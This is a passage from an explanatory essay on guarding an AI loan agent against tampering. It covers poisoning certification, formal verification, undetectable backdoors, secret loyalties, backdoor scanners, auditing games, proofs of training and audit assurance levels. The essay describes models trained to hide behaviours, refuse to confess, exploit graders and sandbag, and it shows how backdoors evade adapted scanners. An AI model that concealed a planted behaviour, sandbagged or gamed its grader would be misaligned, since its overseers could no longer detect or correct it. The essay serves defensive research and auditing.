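Here n₁ and n₂ are the vote counts for the winner and the runner-up, t is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Rewriting a record counts as one deletion and one addition, because the new hash may move the record to a different share and so affect two models. The guarantee therefore covers only about 60 rewritten records. It would again cover about 120 if the lender assigned records by a serial number that the attacker couldn't alter.

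The lender doesn't need clean data to start with. If an employee has already added 100 invented loans, removing them would be 100 deletions, which is within the limit, so the models would have refused this applicant without them too. But if loan officers had treated some group unfairly throughout the million records, all 1,000 models could learn to do the same, and the vote would be unfair despite being secure.

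Each model also learns from only a thousandth of the data, which lowers accuracy. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of their test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. For small colour photographs, which are harder to recognise, they could certify at least half against nine. There may be little room for a better method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much tampering any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as its models need as little data as possible to learn.

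Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models that call tools, as the loan agent does. They divided 50,000 examples of tool calls into 500 shares and trained a separate copy of a billion-weight model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to tamper with at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the 500 copies as a group call a different valid tool. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running all the copies in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

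Longer texts are harder to protect, because one changed token alters the context for every later one. The models must vote on each token before any of them can continue, and a passage is only as secure as its least secure token. In another experiment, which split data about human preferences into 20 shares, the best method guaranteed an average of about eight tokens against one altered example and about one token against nine altered examples, while a refusal letter has about 300 tokens.

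All 500 copies also started from the same base model, so the certificate covers only the data used in the last stage of training. Anyone who corrupted the base model could influence every vote at once. Ghitu and Wicker leave planted triggers and attacks through the prompt to future work.

### Proving a property of a network

Smoothing and voting each build a new, more robust system around a model. *Formal verification* leaves the network unchanged and tries to prove a stated property, meaning that the output meets a given condition for every input in a given range.

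A toy example is a network whose only input, x, is an applicant's savings in tens of thousands of euros. Its first layer computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), its output is y = a − b, and the lender refuses anyone with a negative y. The verifier tries to prove that the lender will refuse nobody with savings between 0 and 10,000 euros. It works out the lowest and highest value each quantity can take, one layer at a time.

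| Range of x | Bounds on a | Bounds on b | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

The first attempt is inconclusive. It allows y to be negative because it combines the lowest a with the highest b, although no applicant has both. The verifier splits the range in two and tries again. In each half y is at least 0, so the property holds for every amount in the range, including amounts nobody has tested. If the verifier finds an x with a negative score, it returns that x as a counterexample. Often it runs out of time before it can prove the property or find a counterexample, because a large network can need an enormous number of splits.

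The best current tools use sloping lines as bounds, which track how a and b move together, and check many splits at once on a GPU. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. A language model with 32 billion weights is more than 200 times that size. One set of problems used two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Transformers are hard to verify, so the designers of that set kept both networks to at most 76,000 weights. The sentence classifier had about 4,000 weights, and its input was a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model had computed from each sentence.

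Verifiers make mistakes too. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. Rounding is part of the problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls proofs that ignore rounding completely irrelevant. That seems too strong where the output clears the required limit by a wide margin, but a borderline result can depend on the machine that runs the network.

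### What anyone can prove about a language model

Researchers have certified much larger language models, but with much weaker guarantees. *BEAVER* (2025) covers models with 4 to 70 billion weights, one prompt at a time. It explores a model's possible answers to that prompt and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy or violate a given property. If answers with 90% of the probability satisfy the property and answers with 4% violate it, the true probability of satisfying it is between 90% and 96%. Further exploration narrows this range. The bound is certain for that prompt, but it no longer applies if an attacker changes even one word.

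*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, would keep its next token under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 40% of cases. The method relies on a safety factor of 2, chosen by experiment because a smaller factor had let false certificates through. With the larger factor, none got through in 450 checks, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none ever will.

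According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), most defences for language models still lack provable guarantees, but verifying individual properties of models with billions of weights should become feasible. No current method could prove that the loan agent ignores every possible instruction hidden in a bank statement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

One response is to check what the system does instead of trying to verify its weights, so the AI itself can remain a black box. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

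In the case of the refused loan, suppose the specification forbids refusing anyone who has no debts, and the world model assumes that the bureau's reports are correct. The verifier could then prove that the lender's agent is safe, even though the agent would still refuse the woman.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this objection in general terms. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world itself. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in such missions. The threats that worry people most involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely or measure in enough detail. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model is accurate.

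*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be vague as long as it is true. It might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For the loan, a sound model would allow for errors in the bureau's reports, and the verifier would then fail to prove the agent safe. The proof could succeed if the agent had to ask applicants to confirm a recorded debt before refusing them, assuming that people without debts never confirm one. This is a real benefit, because the lender would have discovered its mistake from the failed proof before the woman applied.

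Some error will usually remain in the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest quantifying it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Writing the specification can be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be difficult to formalise. Theoretical definitions of harm exist, but the term's boundaries are vague, and a robust rule would need a very detailed world model because many facts can determine whether advice turns out to be harmful. The reply to the critics concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on individual behaviour that doesn't average out. It recommends the approach for power grids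 and supply chains, which scientists understand well.

The two sides disagree less about open-ended decisions than their titles suggest. A system that advises on bank rescues has to predict whether depositors will panic, and depositors watch each other, so their choices don't average out. Whoever writes the specification would also have to decide in advance how much small depositors should lose. A government could still prove narrower properties, for example that the system can never commit more money than parliament has authorised. Such a proof would be useful even though it couldn't show which banks deserve the money.

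### Proofs that AI writes

The labor involved used to be a strong objection to these guarantees, because experts had to write the proofs by hand. AI has weakened that objection considerably. The security firm Trail of Bits notes in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Anthropic has produced a complete proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the verification competition, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers from it. Companies also use machine-checked proofs in products. Lean (2026) describes privacy software at Amazon's cloud business that relies on more than 12,000 lines of proof.

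Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but argued that the earlier steps, modelling and specification, are harder. The defenders reply that AI can also draft the models and specifications and search for cases a specification has missed, while people check the result. They don't want AI to do all of this work, because a faulty or misaligned system could build its own errors into the world model. That seems right, but it leaves people to do the checking, which AI has sped up least.

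A program that has been proved correct can still have bugs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million runs of a version of zlib, a widely used compression program, that its makers had proved correct in Lean. The runs turned up two bugs, but no memory errors in the proved code. One bug was in behaviour that nobody had written a specification for, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits found one, since fixed by Lean's developers, that made Lean accept a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

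The lender could already use such proofs for its debt rule. An AI could write a short program that takes an applicant's income and debts, and prove that the program refuses exactly those applicants whose debts exceed a third of their income. Nobody could then hide an exception for the directors' relatives in the program without invalidating the proof. An attacker would instead have to falsify the income or debt figures, or corrupt the language model that reads them from the documents.

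## Searching a model for hidden tampering

Nobody can yet prove that the language model in the lender's agent is free of planted behaviour, so the lender has to search for it. Finding a backdoor confirms tampering, but finding nothing is strong evidence of a clean model only if the search was likely to detect a backdoor that was there. For many methods, that likelihood is tiny or unknown.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

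*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines *AI integrity* as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. Integrity is at stake only if somebody changes the weights, the training data or the systems that train and run the model, so a thief who merely copies the weights breaches the model's confidentiality but not its integrity.

Some attackers only want to make a model worse at its job, which ordinary performance tests soon reveal. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about *subversion*, which makes the model serve the attacker. The crudest form is systematic bias, such as training the lender's model to mark down everyone from one region. A tester could detect this by submitting enough applications from that region, although people may disagree about what an unbiased result would look like. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant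 until its trigger appears, such as a particular phrase on the application form. A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no fixed trigger, so a model loyal to a property developer would work out which files mattered to the developer and how to help without attracting attention. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not capable of such scheming but might soon be.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term more broadly, so that even a model incapable of such scheming can have a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, and places loyalties on two scales. The first describes what activates the loyalty, from a single narrow trigger to circumstances the model assesses continuously. The second describes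 what the model then does, from one fixed action to whatever it judges useful. A backdoor that approves the developer's tenants whenever a code word appears is at the narrow end of both scales.

It can be hard to tell whether anyone intended a behaviour. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Either a planted loyalty or an accident of training could produce this. Models also develop triggers on their own, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which sums up a research programme for the US intelligence agencies. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows include grass. Attackers can exploit these "natural" trojans in the same way as planted ones, so a working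 trigger does not prove that somebody tampered with the model.

### Ten thousand clean tests

The lender could start by running the model on randomly chosen ordinary applications whose right answers it knows. If the model mishandles a share p of such applications, the chance that it handles 10,000 of them without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. So if there are no failures in 10,000 tests, the lender can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such applications is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, at the same confidence.

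In a year with a million applications, that limit still allows 300 failures. It also holds only for applications like those tested. If a trigger appears in one application in a billion, the chance that 10,000 tests include it is about one in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the lender would need three billion tests, as many applications as it receives in 3,000 years. But an attacker can type the trigger into a form at any time.

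*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with the example of a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train its loan model. The model does well on the bank's random spot checks. Snoogle then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for, so that the model is certain to approve them.

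Testers can choose unusual inputs instead of random ones, but they still have to guess roughly what the trigger is. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that *black-box* evaluation, in which testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, is unlikely to uncover backdoors or sophisticated loyalties.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and her co-authors proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict sense. Their black-box theorem concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Every classifier has a backdoored version for which no efficient tester who can query both versions can find an input on which they differ. An efficient tester is one whose search doesn't become impossibly long as the model's security settings grow. The theorem assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, and the protection of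 the lender's signed log depends on the same assumption.

A second theorem is more alarming because it covers testers with white-box access, but it is narrower because it applies to only two simple types of model. One type is based on "random Fourier features" and the other is a network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training can't efficiently distinguish a backdoored model of either type from an honest one. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. For the first type, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, they involve finding a faint pattern planted in random data.

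Therefore, if those assumptions hold, no general-purpose scanner can be guaranteed to clear every clean model and catch every backdoored one. The white-box theorem does not cover large language models, so it leaves open whether an inspector with access to the weights could always find a backdoor in the lender's agent. It also applies to attackers who train the model themselves, while many attackers can only slip examples into someone else's training data.

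*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with enough labelled examples could learn the triggers used by many of those attackers. The proof applies when information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the responses that the examples teach. Because the model has to learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the trigger were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training would also have failed. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

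However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and usually gets them only after discovering that the backdoor has been used. A lender that had found a few dozen corrupt approvals could use this approach to work out the full trigger, but could not use it to check whether a model has a backdoor without such examples. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the randomness in training.

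### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A lender may be able to remove a backdoor it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

A program that does addition and subtraction but gets 15% of its answers wrong, scattered at random, illustrates the idea. Suppose the user wants 5,000 + 7,000, which is one of the sums it gets wrong. The user picks a random number, say 3,210, and asks for 5,000 + 3,210 and 7,000 − 3,210 instead. The program returns 8,210 and 3,790, and the user asks it to add those, which gives 12,000. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user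 never has to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

This works because anyone can break an addition into random additions and combine the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for machine-learning models when the true answers nearly follow a rule with a suitable structure, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Their methods need no assumptions about the model and no access to its weights. The cleaned-up predictions are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but any single prediction can be wrong.

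The condition on the true answers severely limits the method. The paper also shows that no method of this kind can work for every sort of data. The lender's debt rule is simple enough to meet the condition, but applying it doesn't require a model. Nobody knows whether the correct reading of a bank statement, or the correct choice of banks to rescue, has the structure the method needs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

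Randomised smoothing, which uses the model's most common answer across noisy copies of an input, does not reliably protect against tampering. An attacker who trained the model could corrupt its answers for every input near the chosen one, so the model would give the same wrong answer for all the copies. Further training is also unreliable, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some backdoors survive it. Reese and colleagues list complete removal as an unsolved problem, so a defender who tries to remove a known trojan can't be certain that the model is clean.

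### Scanning the model

The TrojAI programme developed two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has clean models to compare them with. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that causes the misbehaviour. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful method, but it takes far more computation. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

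Newer scanners do well on simple triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 language models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If the lender thought there was a 1% chance that its model had such a backdoor, a clean scan would reduce that chance to roughly one in 800, because the scanner misses about one in eight. The false-alarm rate is less certain. By the same reasoning as for the 10,000 loan tests, no false alarms on 13 models is compatible with a rate of up to about 20%.

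These figures don't carry over to other kinds of trigger. The scanner relies partly on a suspect model reproducing traces of its poisoned training data when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor whose trigger was a theme instead of a fixed phrase, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the theme. Attackers can also adapt to a known scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that a scan of the weights alone recovered a trigger word from 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but from none of 16 after the attacker adapted. Against an attacker like that, a clean scan would leave the lender's 1% unchanged.

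Another method requires testers to guess the hidden behaviour but not its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give a model further training (*fine-tuning*) on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster than one that doesn't.

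They tested this on five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as failing to warn of obvious dangers, that appeared only when the prompt suggested nobody would review the answer. Ten prompting methods could not distinguish the models in any pair, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five. The method also detected a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public Chinese model that sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. Training 5% of the adjustable weights brought out this behaviour 64% as strongly as training all of them. The same training brought out neither of two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in the model.

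The lender could try this with examples of unjustified favours to a property developer. It would have to choose carefully the share of weights that can change, because with too many, a clean model learns the behaviour as well as a tampered one, and with too few, neither model learns anything. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Auditing games

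In an *auditing game*, one team hides a behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it, so the organisers can measure how often a search succeeds. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated without knowing what was hidden. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden behaviour, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

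Four teams are too few to establish how much the access mattered, and people who know the answer can't repeat the test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours ranged from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, made ten guesses at the end of every run, and succeeded if any guess was right.

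| Experiment | Auditor's access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Game by Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data for three teams, prompts only for one | Three of four teams succeeded |
| AuditBench, ordinary chat | Prompts only | 35.5% of runs |
| AuditBench, best prompting tool | Prompts, including raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% of runs |
| AuditBench, best tool that uses the model's internals | Prompts and internal activity | 44% of runs |
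| AuditBench, introspection adapter | Prompts, with extra weights attached to the model | 59% of runs |

The best prompting tool had a second model write many openings for the suspect model to continue. Access to the suspect model's internals helped less than the Marks game would suggest, partly because the agent used the evidence badly. In one case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that passed tests without solving the problem. A tool pointed to features for the input format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the models admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent also had no access to training data, which may explain much of the human teams' advantage.

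How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the tools. When they had taught models the behaviour through demonstrations and then explicitly penalised them for confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The last row of the table comes from *Introspection Adapters* by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026). They gave known behaviours to hundreds of versions of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any version describe its own behaviour when asked. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models gave at least one correct description. Shenoy and colleagues compare their 59% with 53% for the next-best method, but the lead looks much smaller against the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for the prompting tool.

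On a replica of the model from the Marks game, the adapter drew out 16 of 52 related behaviours, compared with two without it, but the model's answers never included the objective behind them. The adapter also does less well if a behaviour was already in the original model the adapter was trained on. With the adapter, the model correctly described two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when they were added afterwards, but only 8% and 10% of the time when they were there from the start. A lender that fine-tunes another company's model could therefore use an adapter to check its own changes more easily than the other company's work.

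Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told to identify it, so the results don't show how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. A separate test by Shenoy and colleagues gives some idea of that risk. It used models that deliberately underperform, or *sandbag*, which ten methods had failed to identify reliably in an earlier auditing game. With the adapter, 33% of these models' answers mentioned sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from models with a different hidden fault. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually, so real cases could be harder to detect.

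A secret loyalty that rarely shows itself is even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits missed a narrow secret loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it favoured, and often missed it even when the auditor did. Monitoring the training data helped.

### Checking the training data

Attacks through training data have already happened. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

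Developers filter their training data, but a filter for such a large collection has to be extraordinarily accurate. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne apply that number to a hypothetical, much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would need to plant 250,000 documents to get 250 through, but at 1,150 tokens each, they would still make up less than 0.0003% of the data.

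The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a much larger model, which nobody has shown. It also assumes, in the developer's favour, that the filter never flags clean text. If the filter flagged 1% of clean documents of the same length, it would flag about 870 million of them, and only about one in 3,500 flagged documents would be poisoned.

Monitoring is more practical for the smaller datasets that developers use in later stages of training. If the lender fine-tunes its model on 6,000 past applications, an auditor could read them all. These datasets are worth checking because an insider can tailor poisoned examples to get past the company's filters, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than text from the internet. Reading can also miss poisoned examples. In one experiment they cite, a language model that knew exactly how an attack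 worked failed to filter them out.

Auditors can also check *data provenance*, the record of where each item came from and what happened to it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the source and date of every document, any changes to it, and, for AI-written text, which model wrote it. They recommend storage that nobody can overwrite and approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset. A developer can test the filter by planting samples known to be malicious and seeing whether it catches them.

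### What a training record proves

The same precautions apply to the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved during training, together with its data sources, settings and test results. More than one person should have to approve the final version, and someone should regularly compare the hash of the model in service with that of the approved file. This would reveal if somebody had replaced the file with a poisoned one.

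A signed training record, like a sealed log entry, can still be false. An auditor could try to repeat the training, but training runs, like the model's answers, are hard to reproduce exactly. A record detailed enough to check every step would also be enormous. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 updates would take 6.4 million gigabytes. Banerjee and Aarne say a scalable solution needs more research.

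A *proof of training* extends verifiable inference to the process that produced the weights. Xia and colleagues describe systems that prove, for each update, that the developer used the committed data and weights and followed the training rule. The proofs for separate steps can be combined into one certificate for the whole run. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning in which only a small set of added weights changes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days, which would be practical for the lender. If training a large model from scratch had the same overhead, proving a month of training would take about 80 years on the same equipment.

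Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. An auditor can replay the training between a few saved checkpoints, which gives a statistical guarantee. Another type of proof shows that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on how long the training was. But it only proves the result of an ordinary test, so it can miss a rare trigger just as easily as that test would.

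A complete proof of training would show that nobody had added unapproved examples, skipped part of the approved data or edited the weights by hand. If the lender's proofs of inference used the same commitment to the final weights, they would also show that nobody had swapped the model afterwards. The proof has to cover training from the very beginning. If the lender proved only its own fine-tuning, any backdoor in the model it started from could remain.

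Verification of a model's training must also cover the random numbers used. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer who controls these numbers can plant a white-box backdoor even while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. They suggest that the verifier could supply the numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. They also warn that verification is much harder when a company is paid for its expertise as well as its computers, because then there is no prescribed procedure to compare the training with.

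Even a valid proof of training does not protect against data that were poisoned before the auditor approved them. Suppose the auditor approves 50,000 past loan files, and a dishonest employee has falsified 250 of them. The proof will still be valid, because the model learned from the approved files. Provenance records might show that one employee had handled all 250, but not that the files were false. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data can tolerate a limited number of such files. Otherwise, somebody has to compare the files with what actually happened to the loans.

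### Whether the threat is addressable

Kwon and colleagues accept that people can already train models with secret loyalties that evade black-box audits, but argue that researchers can still deal with the threat. Their main reason is that a loyalty must benefit someone in particular, which gives auditors a starting point they lack when looking for any possible misbehaviour. They can list the people who would gain from a loyalty.

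This would help the lender a great deal. Its list might include its directors, its software supplier and a few property developers. A tester could insert each name into several hundred loan files and see whether the decisions changed. Testing 40 names in 50 different situations, 20 times each, would take only 40,000 runs. However, the tester would miss a loyalty that depends on a situation they didn't think of.

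Calling the problem "addressable" is also partly a prediction. Forethought's list of research directions includes measuring how well existing defences work against secret loyalties and finding out whether interpretability tools can detect them. Until someone does that work, the lender can't say how much a clean result protects it.

Banerjee and Aarne rely on combining defences because none is adequate alone. If access controls, data monitoring and an audit of the model each independently missed 30% of attacks, only 2.7% would get past all three. In practice the misses may not be independent, because one person could weaken several defences at once. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

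The argument is weaker for a system that advises a government on which banks to rescue. Every bank, its shareholders, its large depositors and several foreign states could gain from a hidden loyalty, so there are many suspects. A favour would also be hard to recognise, because nobody knows which recommendation was right. Changing only the name, as a tester can on a loan form, would not disguise a country's largest bank, because its size and debts identify it.

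## What outside auditors can vouch for

Someone who is refused a loan can't scan the lender's model or search its training data herself, so she has to rely on somebody who has. Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation that compares evidence with set standards. Companies also audit themselves, but they rarely publish the results, and outsiders tend not to believe these audits.

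### From claim to opinion

If the lender hires an audit firm, the two must first agree on a testable claim, for example that during 2026 the agent refused applicants only if their unpaid debts exceeded a third of their income.

Auditors also need criteria. Refusing the woman was correct if "unpaid debts" means the debts in the bureau's report, but wrong if it means what she really owed. An honest and competent auditor could reach either result, depending on a definition that the lender may have written. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors set criteria themselves instead of only validating the company's. Their proposal concerns the companies that build the most capable AI models, but much of it applies to any audit.

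The criteria determine what access the auditor needs. An auditor can check refusals against the bureau's reports using only the log and the policy, but needs to contact applicants and their creditors to check real debts. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. At the lender, someone who answers complaints might know that applicants often dispute the bureau's figures.

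The auditor can also check a random sample of decisions. Suppose the lender refused 200,000 people during the year, and the auditor picks 300 of them from the log. All 300 refusals agree with the bureau's reports, but when the auditor contacts the creditors, three people turn out to have had debts within the limit. That suggests an error rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 400 to 5,800 people. The woman is almost certainly not in the sample, so the audit can estimate how often the lender makes this kind of mistake without detecting the one it made in her case.

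Brundage and colleagues would let the company respond to the findings before publication. The lender might show that one of the three did owe the money, but it should have no say over the auditors' conclusion.

The auditor then writes an opinion. In other industries, auditors give either *limited* assurance, which usually means they found nothing to suggest the claim was false, or *reasonable* assurance, for which they do enough work to say it is true. Here the auditor can give neither for a claim about real debts, but could still vouch for the narrower claim that the agent applied the policy correctly to the figures it received.

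The opinion also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to lapse automatically when one of its stated assumptions stops being true. The lender's auditor could list the hashes of the model's weights and instructions, so anyone could see when the opinion no longer covered the system in use.

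### Joining the evidence

An *assurance case* joins separate pieces of evidence into one argument. It starts with a single claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the main claim is that a system is safe. For the claim that the lender refuses nobody whose real debts are within its limit, a short one might look like this:

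| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains every refusal, unaltered | Signed roots held by a witness; letters go out only through the recording software | Somebody sent a refusal by another route |
| The named model produced the logged outputs | Proofs of inference for a random sample | Somebody altered a decision outside the sample |
| The model applied the policy correctly to ordinary applications | The auditor's own calculations for a random sample | The model makes rare mistakes |
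| **Weakest link: the debts and incomes were correct** | The bureau's assurance that its reports are accurate | The bureau has made a mistake |
| Nobody planted an exception | Tests with suspects' names; a scan of the model; training records | The trigger is one that nobody tested |

The main claim needs all five smaller ones, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If the auditor is 99% sure of four and 90% sure of the fifth, the main claim would be at most 90% probable even if the lender bought a cryptographic proof for every decision. The lender would do better to ask applicants to confirm a recorded debt before refusing them, which would also cost much less. The claim in the last row would then probably be the weakest.

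Missing rows are harder to notice than weak ones. For example, this table has no row for applicants who gave up because the agent kept asking them for more documents, although the lender effectively refused them too.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can write similar opinions after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for audits of leading AI developers.

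| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
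| 2, moderate: months | Some access to model internals; training and testing records; interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| 3, high: several years | All weights and training data; the authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
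| 4, very high: continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several teams | Very little | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

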